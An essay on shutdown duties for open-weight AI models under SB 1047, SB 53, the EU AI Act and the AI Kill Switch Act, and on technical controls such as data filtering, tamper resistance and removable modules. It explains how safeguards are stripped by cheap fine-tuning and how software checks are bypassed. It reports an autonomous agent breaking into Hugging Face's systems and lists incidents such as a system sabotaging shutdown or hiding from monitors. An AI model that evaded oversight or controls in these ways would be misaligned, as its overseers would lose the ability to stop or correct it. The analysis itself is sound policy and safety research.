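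The California legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of at least $100 million. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines a "covered model derivative" as any copy or modified version of such a model. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new one only by using at least 3×10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have had no duties under the bill.

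Calvin, who worked for a group that supported the bill, writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that no agency could have changed the $10 million figure. A modifier also had to reach the threshold alone to count as a developer. Five people could each have spent $3 million improving the same model in turn, for a total of $15 million, without any of them becoming a developer, unless they had coordinated to evade the rule.

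The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model but doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. The European Commission (2025) suggests in its guidelines a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original. Modifiers who can't find out or estimate that figure use a third of 10^25 operations if the original is in the Act's highest-risk class, and a third of 10^23 otherwise. For the smallest models covered by California's SB 1047, that bill's threshold is 30% of the original computing, close to the European 33%. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the European threshold would be eleven times higher than California's.

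Both thresholds are far above what removing safeguards requires. If removing them costs $50, the $10 million threshold in SB 1047 is 200,000 times higher. The European threshold is a third of the computing used to train the original model. Computing grows roughly in proportion to the amount of training text, so that means about a third of the text. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), this is about 3.3 trillion tokens, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each uses one million. Compression and simple merging involve no training, so they fall below the threshold however many people use the result.

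A good argument for setting the thresholds high is that most modifiers are individuals or small companies adapting a model for ordinary purposes, and few could handle the paperwork required of a large developer. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and even then they need to document only their own changes. Other laws still apply to modifiers. For example, someone who publishes sexual images of a real person without consent can be breaking the law regardless of how much computing was involved.

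But the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much more dangerous the modification makes it. Under the Commission's principle, a modifier becomes a provider by significantly changing a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and a modification that uses little computing could do that to a very capable model. The one-third figure is only indicative and the guidelines are not legally binding, so the Commission could in theory treat such a case differently, but it would have to depart from the test it has told modifiers to rely on.

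SB 1047 dealt with cheap modifications by placing duties on the original developer. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether others could modify the model to make it more dangerous, and take reasonable care that derivatives would not cause or materially enable a catastrophe. After release, its shutdown duty would have covered only the copies it still controlled. The bill would not have required a stranger who removed the safeguards for $50 and put the result online to be able to shut down the modified model.

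## Technical attempts to keep control of published weights

A shutdown duty could cover more if developers could build some control into a model before publishing it. This might be a switch that halts copies other people hold, or a lock that lets the weights run only on approved computers. A more modest aim is to limit what the copies can do, so that they still run but are less useful for causing harm. Switches and locks are most relevant to a duty to stop, but most published research is about limits.

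### Expiry dates and licence checks

The simplest switch is an expiry date. A developer could publish a model with a program that runs it but won't start after December 31, 2027. A user can set the computer's clock back, delete the line of code that reads the date, or load the weights into different software. The weights are a list of numbers, so only the software running them can check the date.

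A licence check with the developer's server would let the developer choose when to disable the model, but users could avoid the check by running the weights in other software.

A developer could try to train the check into the weights, so that the model gives useful answers only when a request contains a secret code. But the developer can't change weights that others have already downloaded, so it could never cancel a code, and if one customer leaked the code, it would unlock every copy. Users could also train the model further to answer without the code.

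Removable checks can still help people who want to comply. A hospital may not know that a developer has withdrawn the model it uses, and a program that looked for withdrawal notices every morning could warn the staff or stop the model automatically. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* makes a similar case for publishing content filters alongside a model. The filters protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, even though users can trivially disable them.

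### Encrypted weights and licensed chips

To make a check hard to remove, the developer has to prevent users from reading the weights. It can encrypt the files and give the key only to secure hardware. Some data-centre chips have a protected area of memory that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The chip proves to the developer's server that it is genuine and is running approved software. The server then sends the key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area and outputs only the answers. If each key expires after a day, the developer can stop the model within a day by not renewing the key.

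This lets the developer shut the model down, but the release is no longer open. Users can't inspect the weights, compress them for a cheaper machine or keep the model running if the developer goes out of business. The developer could allow some fine-tuning inside the protected area, which would restore part of what users had lost, but the result would still be closer to a hosted model running in the customer's building. That may suit a bank or a hospital that has to keep its data on its own premises. The developer's control would also depend on every chip staying secure, because anyone who extracted the weights from one could publish a readable copy.

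Anyone who holds readable weights can run them without the check, so the developer can enforce it only by withholding readable weights, which means the model is no longer open-weight.

Licensed chips might offer a way around this, because they restrict the computer rather than the file. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid operating licence. If a regulator learned that a company was running a banned model on such chips, it could refuse to renew their licences, and the chips would stop working even though the company had readable weights.

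But the regulator would first have to find out who was running the model. Such a licence also covers a chip rather than a particular model, so withdrawing it would halt everything else the company ran on that chip. Chips sold before the scheme began would keep working, as would the phones that can run the smallest models. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, versions of the technology exist, but CNAS thinks they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to coordinate to ensure that every cutting-edge AI chip had the mechanism. Licensed chips might one day help a government stop the largest models, but a developer can't add them to a release.

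### Filtering the training data

If copies will circulate indefinitely, the developer can try to make the model less dangerous before releasing it. Training it to refuse harmful requests does little, since the model still has the dangerous knowledge and users can easily undo the refusals. The developer can also filter the training data, for example by removing text about dangerous pathogens, to try to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge.

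O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using the same design but different data. For the filtered models, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the main dataset. The strictest version removed all of them. A milder version did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage a small AI classifier read the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

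The researchers then tested the models on facts that relate to biological weapons but are not themselves dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance in a harder format that didn't show the choices together, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

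The researchers then trained the models on the kind of text that had been filtered out, using up to 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly broke the added safeguards but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous subject.

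The filtered models still did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a passage could read it without the model, which may then add little. Circuit breaking, a further round of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject, made the models less able to use supplied passages. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with supplied text.

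Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for a run of ten thousand steps costs about $50. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable text, and some attackers would also lack the skill to use it. Computing per token grows roughly in proportion to a model's size, so using the same amount of text on a model a hundred times larger would cost about $5,000, still a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

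Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on models that learn patterns in proteins, which developers usually publish with open weights. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights and removed viral proteins from the training data. Filtering made the larger models clearly worse at tasks involving viruses but left them about as good at other tasks. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 even for the largest model.

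Recovery did take more computing as models grew, at least nine times as much for a model with 650 million weights as for one with 150 million, and another three to six times as much at 3 billion. Filtering could therefore become a serious obstacle in much larger models. But most of the relevant protein data is public, so an attacker could easily find it. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the data or to the models themselves. Controlling access to the models would mean giving up open release.

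Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues judge from existing studies that removing a whole scientific field works better than removing a niche topic or a general tendency such as toxicity. They cite one test on gpt-oss in which filtering did not work. They leave open whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, which draw on much the same knowledge. The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 was about this kind of ability, so filtering may be least reliable for the danger that has already led a government to order a model offline.

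### Training models to resist modification

Another approach is to train the model so that later harmful training has little effect. This looked promising in 2024, when *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated attacks, and reported resistance to real attacks of up to 5,000 training steps.

Later tests found weaknesses in TAR. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) recounts that other researchers overturned the early conclusions about TAR and RepNoise, another 2024 method, by changing details such as the random starting point or the fine-tuning data. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the TAR model it tested scored only about 18% on a test of general ability, compared with about 45% without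 TAR, so few people would want to use it.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models against nine kinds of tampering. They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general test, since a model that barely functions is of little use to an attacker. Every model, including five with special defences, reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. Most of the tests used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, but a smaller number of trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results.

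Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker trains for longer. They applied six defences to each of four models and continued the same harmful training at three speeds. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. At the highest speed, the defended versions of Llama 3.1 finished within 0.013 points of the undefended one. The defences did have some effect. One kept harmfulness low throughout on one model, and in several runs the model lost general ability as it became more harmful. But the developer has to choose a defence before release, without knowing how long an attacker will later choose to train.

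Some of these defences are meant to make the model self-destruct, so that harmful fine-tuning ruins its general abilities. They are the nearest thing to an off switch inside the weights, but even a perfect version would respond to a type of training, not to an order from the developer. It would not affect a copy that someone misused without fine-tuning it.

Methods applied during the original training have had more encouraging results. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) improved on ordinary filtering by removing individual words and fragments instead of whole documents. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and used some of the removed text to train the model away from the subject. Using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they filtered out the fifth of the training data most related to medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps,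 they added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

They then measured how much medical text a model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results in millions of tokens for their smallest and largest models.

| Method | 113 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 | 0.23 |
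| Filtering documents, then unlearning after training | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training (DETER) | 0.39 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, DETER required about 20 times as much text as filtering alone, compared with three times in the smallest. Ability in other subjects fell only slightly, though it fell more in biology, the closest subject. If the advantage kept growing with model size, it could matter a great deal for leading models, but nobody has tested that. The protection is still weak at the sizes tested, since two million tokens is about 0.01% of what the largest model trained on, and one data-centre chip could process them in roughly a minute.

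These figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, mainly because the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict medical text as well as the unfiltered one, while *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer expert questions. A regulator that required "resistance to 10 million tokens" would also have to specify the test.

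Filtering harmful material out of the training data doesn't guarantee tamper resistance either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that complete filtering leaves no information in the weights about the specific harmful data the developer excluded. But this doesn't determine how quickly the model could learn that material later, and harmless data may already have taught it much of what it needs. In the paper's experiments, a small change to the weights slowed later learning without removing more data or altering the model's answers at release. A developer can therefore find out how resistant a model is only by trying to modify it, and would have to do so before release.

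### Removable modules

Filtering produces one model with fixed gaps in its knowledge. A company that wanted one model with advanced virology for approved laboratories and another without it for everyone else would have to train each separately. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a way to get both from a single training run.

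The GRAM method adds small groups of extra weights, called modules, throughout the network, with one module for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module learns from all of it, but the shared weights learn from only some of it (about half in the main experiment). Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can later delete.

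The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Since each module can be present or absent, one training run yields 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did and hardly affected general performance. Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, up to 5 billion weights, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size.

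GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training data by subject. With the relevant module deleted, the GRAM model was as good at a removed subject as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. The figure for a filtered model was 85%, because the unlabelled text had taught it much of the subject. This could be an advantage in practice, since a developer labelling trillions of words is bound to miss some relevant text.

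The evidence that GRAM resists modification is weaker. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with only about 0.5 million tokens. GRAM withstood this about as well as filtering did, and much better than a method that removes knowledge after training. But they expect a larger attack would partly succeed even against a filtered model. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports using the underlying technique on models with up to 32 billion weights. Those experiments added modules to models after their main training, so they don't show that GRAM works at that size.

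Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary and says that no Claude model uses GRAM. The "off switch" would be useful mainly to a company that hosts the model. Anthropic could turn off the virology module for most customers, leave it on for a trusted laboratory, and change either setting later. The developer of an open-weight model would have to delete the module before release, because anyone with the weights could turn it on. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic mentioned this research as a possible way to make them safer.

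Filtering the training data has the best evidence of reducing harm from published weights, and suppression during training may make it more effective. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped to produce *Deep Ignorance*, ranks control of the training data as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models. Filtering is most likely to deter people who lack the data, skill or patience to teach a model what was filtered out. But the developer has to foresee the danger, because filtering can't be applied to a model already in circulation. None of these methods lets the developer carry out an order to stop a model whose weights are readable and run on ordinary hardware.

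## Which copies shutdown laws cover

Developers can't build a reliable off switch into published weights, so the effect of a shutdown law depends heavily on which copies of a model it covers. Lawmakers have not always specified this. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that it is still "dangerously unclear" what an AI kill switch would shut off.

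A shutdown law could cover every copy of a model, only the copies its developer controls, or only hosted services. Suppose a developer runs a model on its own computers to serve customers and do private research. A cloud company offers the same model to its own customers, and 1,000 other people have downloaded it. A law about every copy would cover all of these, but no developer could comply with it because it could not shut down the downloaded copies. A law about the developer's copies would cover the developer's service and research, but not the downloads and usually not the cloud company's service. A law about hosted services would cover both services, but not the private research or the downloads.

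### "Full shutdown" in SB 1047

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Legislators changed the definition of that phrase three times before passing the bill.

| Version | What a full shutdown would have stopped |
|---|---|
| Before June 2024 | The model and all its copies and derivatives on computers held by "a person" |
| June 5 | The same, but only on computers held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster, and with an exception for some licences |
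| June 18 (committee proposal) | Training, the model, and any derivatives the developer controls |
| Late August (final) | Training, plus the model and any derivatives, if the developer controls them |

The earliest of these definitions covered computers in the "custody, control, or possession" of a person, which could mean either the person who had the shutdown duty or anyone. If it meant anyone, the developer of an open-weight model would have needed a way to stop copies on strangers' laptops.

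The June 5 version replaced "a person" with the original developer or someone who operates a computing cluster, a large group of linked data-centre machines. It also counted computers that someone else provided remotely by agreement, which would include rented cloud servers. The definition could therefore still have covered a copy run on a rented server by someone with no connection to the developer.

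An exception in SB 1047 excluded most such copies from the shutdown duty. It applied to models obtained under a licence that was neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor separately negotiated. The MIT and Apache licences fit this description because they offer everyone the same terms. But Meta approved researchers one by one for its first LLaMA model, so that licence was arguably discretionary. If a company had released a model that way and it was large enough for SB 1047 to cover, the exception might not have applied. A developer that vetted recipients could then have had a wider shutdown duty than one that gave its model to everybody.

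The California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and argued that the clause would impede open release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, acknowledges that the clause had worried the open-source community and proposes a simpler definition. It says that the new wording would let developers build the shutdown ability into the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of the model itself, and that the models users download will not contain "an immutable kill switch".

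The proposed wording did not fully achieve this. It defined a full shutdown as stopping "any" of three things: the training of a model, the model itself, or the derivatives that a developer controls. Only the derivatives were limited to those under the developer's control. Because of the word "any", a developer could also have argued that being able to stop training was enough to comply.

The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), fixed both problems. A full shutdown had to stop "all" of the items, and the limit to what a developer controls now applied to the model as well as its derivatives. The bill also counted an unmodified copy as a derivative. The shutdown duty therefore didn't cover a copy on a stranger's disk, whether exact or fine-tuned, because the developer didn't control it.

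The bill did not define "controlled", and some cases would have been hard to decide. Amazon cut off its cloud customers' access to Fable 5 when Anthropic asked. If a contract gives the developer the right to require this, a court would probably find that the developer controls the copy. The developer has no such right over a cloud company that has simply downloaded the weights under an open licence. The shutdown duty would also not have covered stolen copies, though the bill separately required developers to protect their weights and report thefts.

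Before training a model, the developer had to have the ability to shut it down. It also had to describe in detail the conditions for using that ability, and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure such as power or water. In the June version, the state's attorney general could ask a court to order a full shutdown if a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. But the definition of a full shutdown was limited, so such an order might not have covered downloaded copies either.

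In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supported the bill and thought it had never been meant to cover other people's copies. He still objected that developers of open-weight models had received an exception that undermined the shutdown clause's purpose, because their models can't meet the safety need behind it. He is right that the clause would have done least for the models that are hardest to stop. But requiring developers to stop other people's copies would not have stopped any of those copies. It could only have worked by discouraging developers from publishing their models, and the bill already addressed that decision separately by forbidding releases that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

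### SB 53 and disclosure

In 2025 Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, proposed SB 53, a narrower bill that relied mainly on transparency. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes an amendment that would have required large developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model "under their control" in a critical incident. According to the analysis, this was only a disclosure requirement. A developer that could not shut down its model could have complied by saying so.

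The disclosure would have been more useful for hosted models than for published ones. If a company had admitted that it could not stop its own service, customers and officials would have learned something important. But a company that had published its weights could truthfully have said it could shut down its models, because the question covered only models under its control, and the public would have learned nothing about the downloaded copies. For open-weight models, asking which copies the developer could not stop would be more informative.

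The July 2025 draft also applied the same limit to critical incidents, requiring developers to publish their response plans only "to the extent that" they controlled the model. Their duty to publish a risk report when they deployed a model had no such limit, and the draft defined deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy. A company that published weights would therefore have had to report on the risks at release, but would not have needed a plan for copies it no longer controlled.

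The final version of SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, does not appear to include the shutdown disclosure. The law requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A developer may choose to discuss shutdown there, but the law does not separately require it to disclose whether it can shut a model down.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require the ability to stop a model and would give the government power to order one stopped. Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) introduced it on July 23, 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

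Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes the bill as a requirement for "developers of the most powerful AI systems". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* also describes it that way. But the definitions in U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) depend on who runs a model, not on who made it. The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" for such a system if it meets all of these conditions:

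- It operates the system, or operates something that incorporates it.
- It makes the system available to others through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or a "similar mechanism".
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

A company that offers the system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

The revenue condition could exclude new models, which may be the ones regulators most want to be able to stop. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it earned nothing from that model in 2025. If each model counts as a separate system, Anthropic could not have been a covered entity for Fable 5 before January 2027, whatever it earned from the model in 2026. The bill does not specify that successive models count as one system, though it would work better if they did.

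#### Required abilities and triggers

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would write the detailed rules through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 90 days of the bill becoming law. The rules would have to require covered companies to be able to:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures for less serious risks, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version, all of which a host can do.

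DHS could order a company to act only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something that a developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
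- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Most of these concern a system that escapes human control. They fit deliberate misuse less well, which is a large part of the worry about open weights. Misuse might count as conduct that the developer did not intend, but only after it had caused deaths or losses on the required scale. The Fable 5 order of June 2026 would probably have failed this test, because the government was worried about what users could get the model to do, and nobody had reported a disaster or a loss of control.

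The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach began inside an internal OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have covered the incident that preceded it. SB 1047's shutdown duty would have fit better, because it applied to any sufficiently large model the developer controlled, whether or not customers could use it.

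#### Orders and fines

A company would have to carry out a DHS order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and usage records, and confirm to DHS that it had complied. DHS would then have to verify compliance, for example by inspecting the company's premises. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order.

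Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, a company that had earned $500 million from a system would lose all of it in 25 days. Fines this large give a company a strong reason to obey if it can.

#### How the bill treats open-weight models

Rep. Ted Lieu said in a CNBC interview on August 6 that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to a report reproduced in his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). He called these models "a difficult problem" because once a company releases them, people can take them and change whatever they want. He left open whether they might later "be part of the alert system".

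The definitions support him where a company only publishes weights. Such a company may run the model internally, but it doesn't offer the model through an interface or a hosted service. A download page is probably not a "similar mechanism", because a download gives people the model itself, while an interface or hosted service lets them use a copy that stays with the host. A company that gives its weights away is also unlikely to earn $500 million a year from them.

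Lieu's statement is less accurate for a company that publishes a model and also sells access to it. If the hosted service earns enough, the company is a covered entity and must be able to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity". This most naturally means the company's own service, but the bill defines the technology as the AI system, not particular copies of it, and unlike SB 1047, it doesn't limit the requirement to what the developer controls. A strict official could argue that the system has not shut down while thousands of people are still running it.

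The rest of the bill does not settle this. A company must tell users about an order only "to the extent practicable", but that phrase doesn't apply to the shutdown itself. Any order must be proportionate to the incident, and DHS must consider good-faith efforts when it sets a fine. Both provisions would help a company that couldn't reach downloaded copies, but neither clearly excuses it. Lieu's remarks suggest he intended the narrower meaning, though a court would give more weight to the wording than to an interview. Adding "under its control" to the shutdown requirement would resolve the ambiguity.

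The bill might already give Lieu part of the alert system he mentioned. A covered company would have to tell DHS within 15 days of learning of a covered incident "relating to" the technology, and this requirement doesn't seem limited to incidents on the company's own servers. A company that both published and hosted a model might therefore have to report a serious incident involving a stranger's copy. DHS might also be able to order changes to the hosted service in response, though the stranger's copy would keep running. Such an order could make sense if the incident revealed a fault in the model, since the hosted version would probably have the same fault.

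The bill would also require DHS to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days and every year after that, taking into account how companies make the weights available. DHS could use these updates to cover companies that only publish weights, or to state that downloaded copies aren't covered.

As of November 26, 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. House Democrats had elected Lieu to chair their caucus eight days earlier, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January. If Congress doesn't pass it by then, someone will have to reintroduce it.

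### Recall under the EU AI Act

*Article 93* of the European Union's AI Act says the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" if the Commission considers the measure "necessary and appropriate". The article makes no exception for models with published weights.

The Commission has been able to use this power since August 2, 2026. According to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with companies and uses the formal powers only when discussions are not enough. The AI Office may also open a formal dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of a model in the highest-risk class offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

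Such a "request" is close to an order, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for any company with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million. Christoph treats withdrawal and recall as the most extreme of the AI Office's options, and notes that the unit responsible for the highest-risk models is small.

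#### What "recall" and "withdrawal" mean

Article 3 of the Act defines "recall" and "withdrawal", but only for AI systems. A recall is any measure meant to return a system to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use after deployers have received it. A withdrawal is any measure meant to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. The Act treats a model as one component of a system, which also needs other parts, such as a user interface. So neither definition strictly applies when Article 93 refers to recalling "the model".

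The mismatch probably would not stop the Commission from using the power. A court would likely give the words a similar meaning for models, because part of Article 93 would otherwise have no effect. It is harder to say how well that meaning suits a file that anyone can copy.

Withdrawal fits fairly well, because a provider can stop its own supply of a model even if other people keep passing it on.

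Recall is a poor fit for open-weight models, though the legal definition is broader than the everyday meaning. It covers measures that *aim* at return or disablement, so a provider might carry out a recall without getting every copy back. The provider could announce the danger, ask known users to delete the model and end licences whose terms allow it. Since the provider would know few of the people who have the weights, the Commission would have to decide how much effort was enough. Article 93 gives little guidance on this beyond the word "appropriate".

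The reference to deployers creates another gap. The Act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. This definition covers a bank that runs the model but not a hobbyist who runs it at home. If the Commission applied it strictly, a provider could complete a recall without trying to contact hobbyists.

### Three companies under each text

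The table compares what these texts would require three companies to be able to stop or disclose for the same model, assuming it cost enough to train for every threshold to apply. The publisher only offers the weights for download. The publisher-host offers the same download and also sells access to the model, as Z.ai does with GLM-5.2. The cloud company didn't train the model but has downloaded the weights and sells access to it.

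| Text | Publisher | Publisher-host | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version | Training and its own copies | Training and its own copies, including the hosted service | No shutdown duty as a developer |
| SB 53, committee proposal | Disclose whether it can stop its own copies | Disclose whether it can stop its own copies, including the hosted service | No duty |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No duty | Its hosted service, if it earns enough; downloaded copies are unclear | Its hosted service, if it earns enough |
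| EU AI Act, Article 93 | On request, stop supply and attempt a recall | On request, stop supply, close the hosted service and attempt a recall | No duty as a provider |

Suppose researchers discover a serious danger a month after release. SB 1047 would have required the publisher to be able to switch off any copies on its own machines. If it had finished training and kept only an archived file, there would have been nothing to switch off. A publisher that also hosted the model could have closed its service, which might have protected many customers. But those customers could have moved right away to a cloud company offering the same model. SB 1047 gave shutdown duties to developers, and the cloud company hadn't trained the model. The cloud company's separate duties on computing clusters concerned customers training large models, not those running them.

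The AI Kill Switch Act would do better here because its requirements don't depend on who trained the model. If the cloud company earned $500 million from the model last year, the company would have to be able to stop serving it. But the revenue test applies to each company separately, and open weights make it easy for many companies to sell the same model. If 20 unrelated cloud companies each earned $100 million from it, none would be covered, even though their combined revenue would be $2 billion. A closed model with the same revenue would usually be sold by its developer and a few partners, so at least one of them would probably meet the test.

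Article 93 has the opposite gap. It is the only one of these texts under which an authority could demand action from the publisher after release, but the authority can address that demand only to the model's provider. A cloud company that serves someone else's model unchanged, under the original developer's name, is not normally its provider, so a request to the publisher would not by itself oblige the cloud company to stop. Under a licence such as MIT or Apache, the publisher could not oblige it to stop either. Other parts of the Act let national authorities act against a risky AI system, such as a chat service built on the model, and the Article 3 definitions do fit there.

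## Is a shutdown duty a ban on open release?

Critics of shutdown laws often object that such a law would ban open-weight models without saying so. Their argument has five steps:

1. A shutdown duty requires a developer to be able to stop every copy of its model.
2. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the power to stop other people's copies.
3. So no developer can publish a model's weights and comply with the duty.
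4. A duty that nobody can meet while doing something forbids that thing.
5. Forbidding open release would do more harm than good.

If all five claims are true, lawmakers should not impose a shutdown duty. Hardly anyone disputes that developers give up control of a model when they publish its weights. The main disagreements are about which copies the law covers and whether restricting open release would be harmful.

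### The 2024 campaign against SB 1047

The objection that a shutdown duty would amount to a ban on open release became prominent in the summer of 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024) replied to two of the bill's loudest opponents, the startup funder Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It quotes the charge that the bill's kill switch and safety tests "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Meta complained to Wiener of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, law professor Mark Lemley said he thought companies that release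 their code would find it essentially impossible to track other people's changes and make sure an off switch still works.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, predicted in her *Fortune* op-ed *‘The Godmother of AI’* (2024) that the kill switch would "devastate the open-source community" because programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone might delete. The next day, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that no entrepreneur would build a product on a system if its developer "could pull the plug at any time" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

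Lemley's complaint and Li's can't both be true of the same copy. If a developer can't stop a downloaded model, the people building on it have no reason to fear a shutdown, and if the developer can stop it, the developer can comply with the law. A critic could still argue that the law would be either impossible to obey or, if someone invented a working switch, bad for users. Even then, Lofgren's prediction is too strong, since many companies build products on hosted models, which the host can withdraw at any time.

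### Does the duty cover every copy?

Wiener answered in July 2024 that the shutdown clause was always meant only for models the developer controls. He said a recent amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession.

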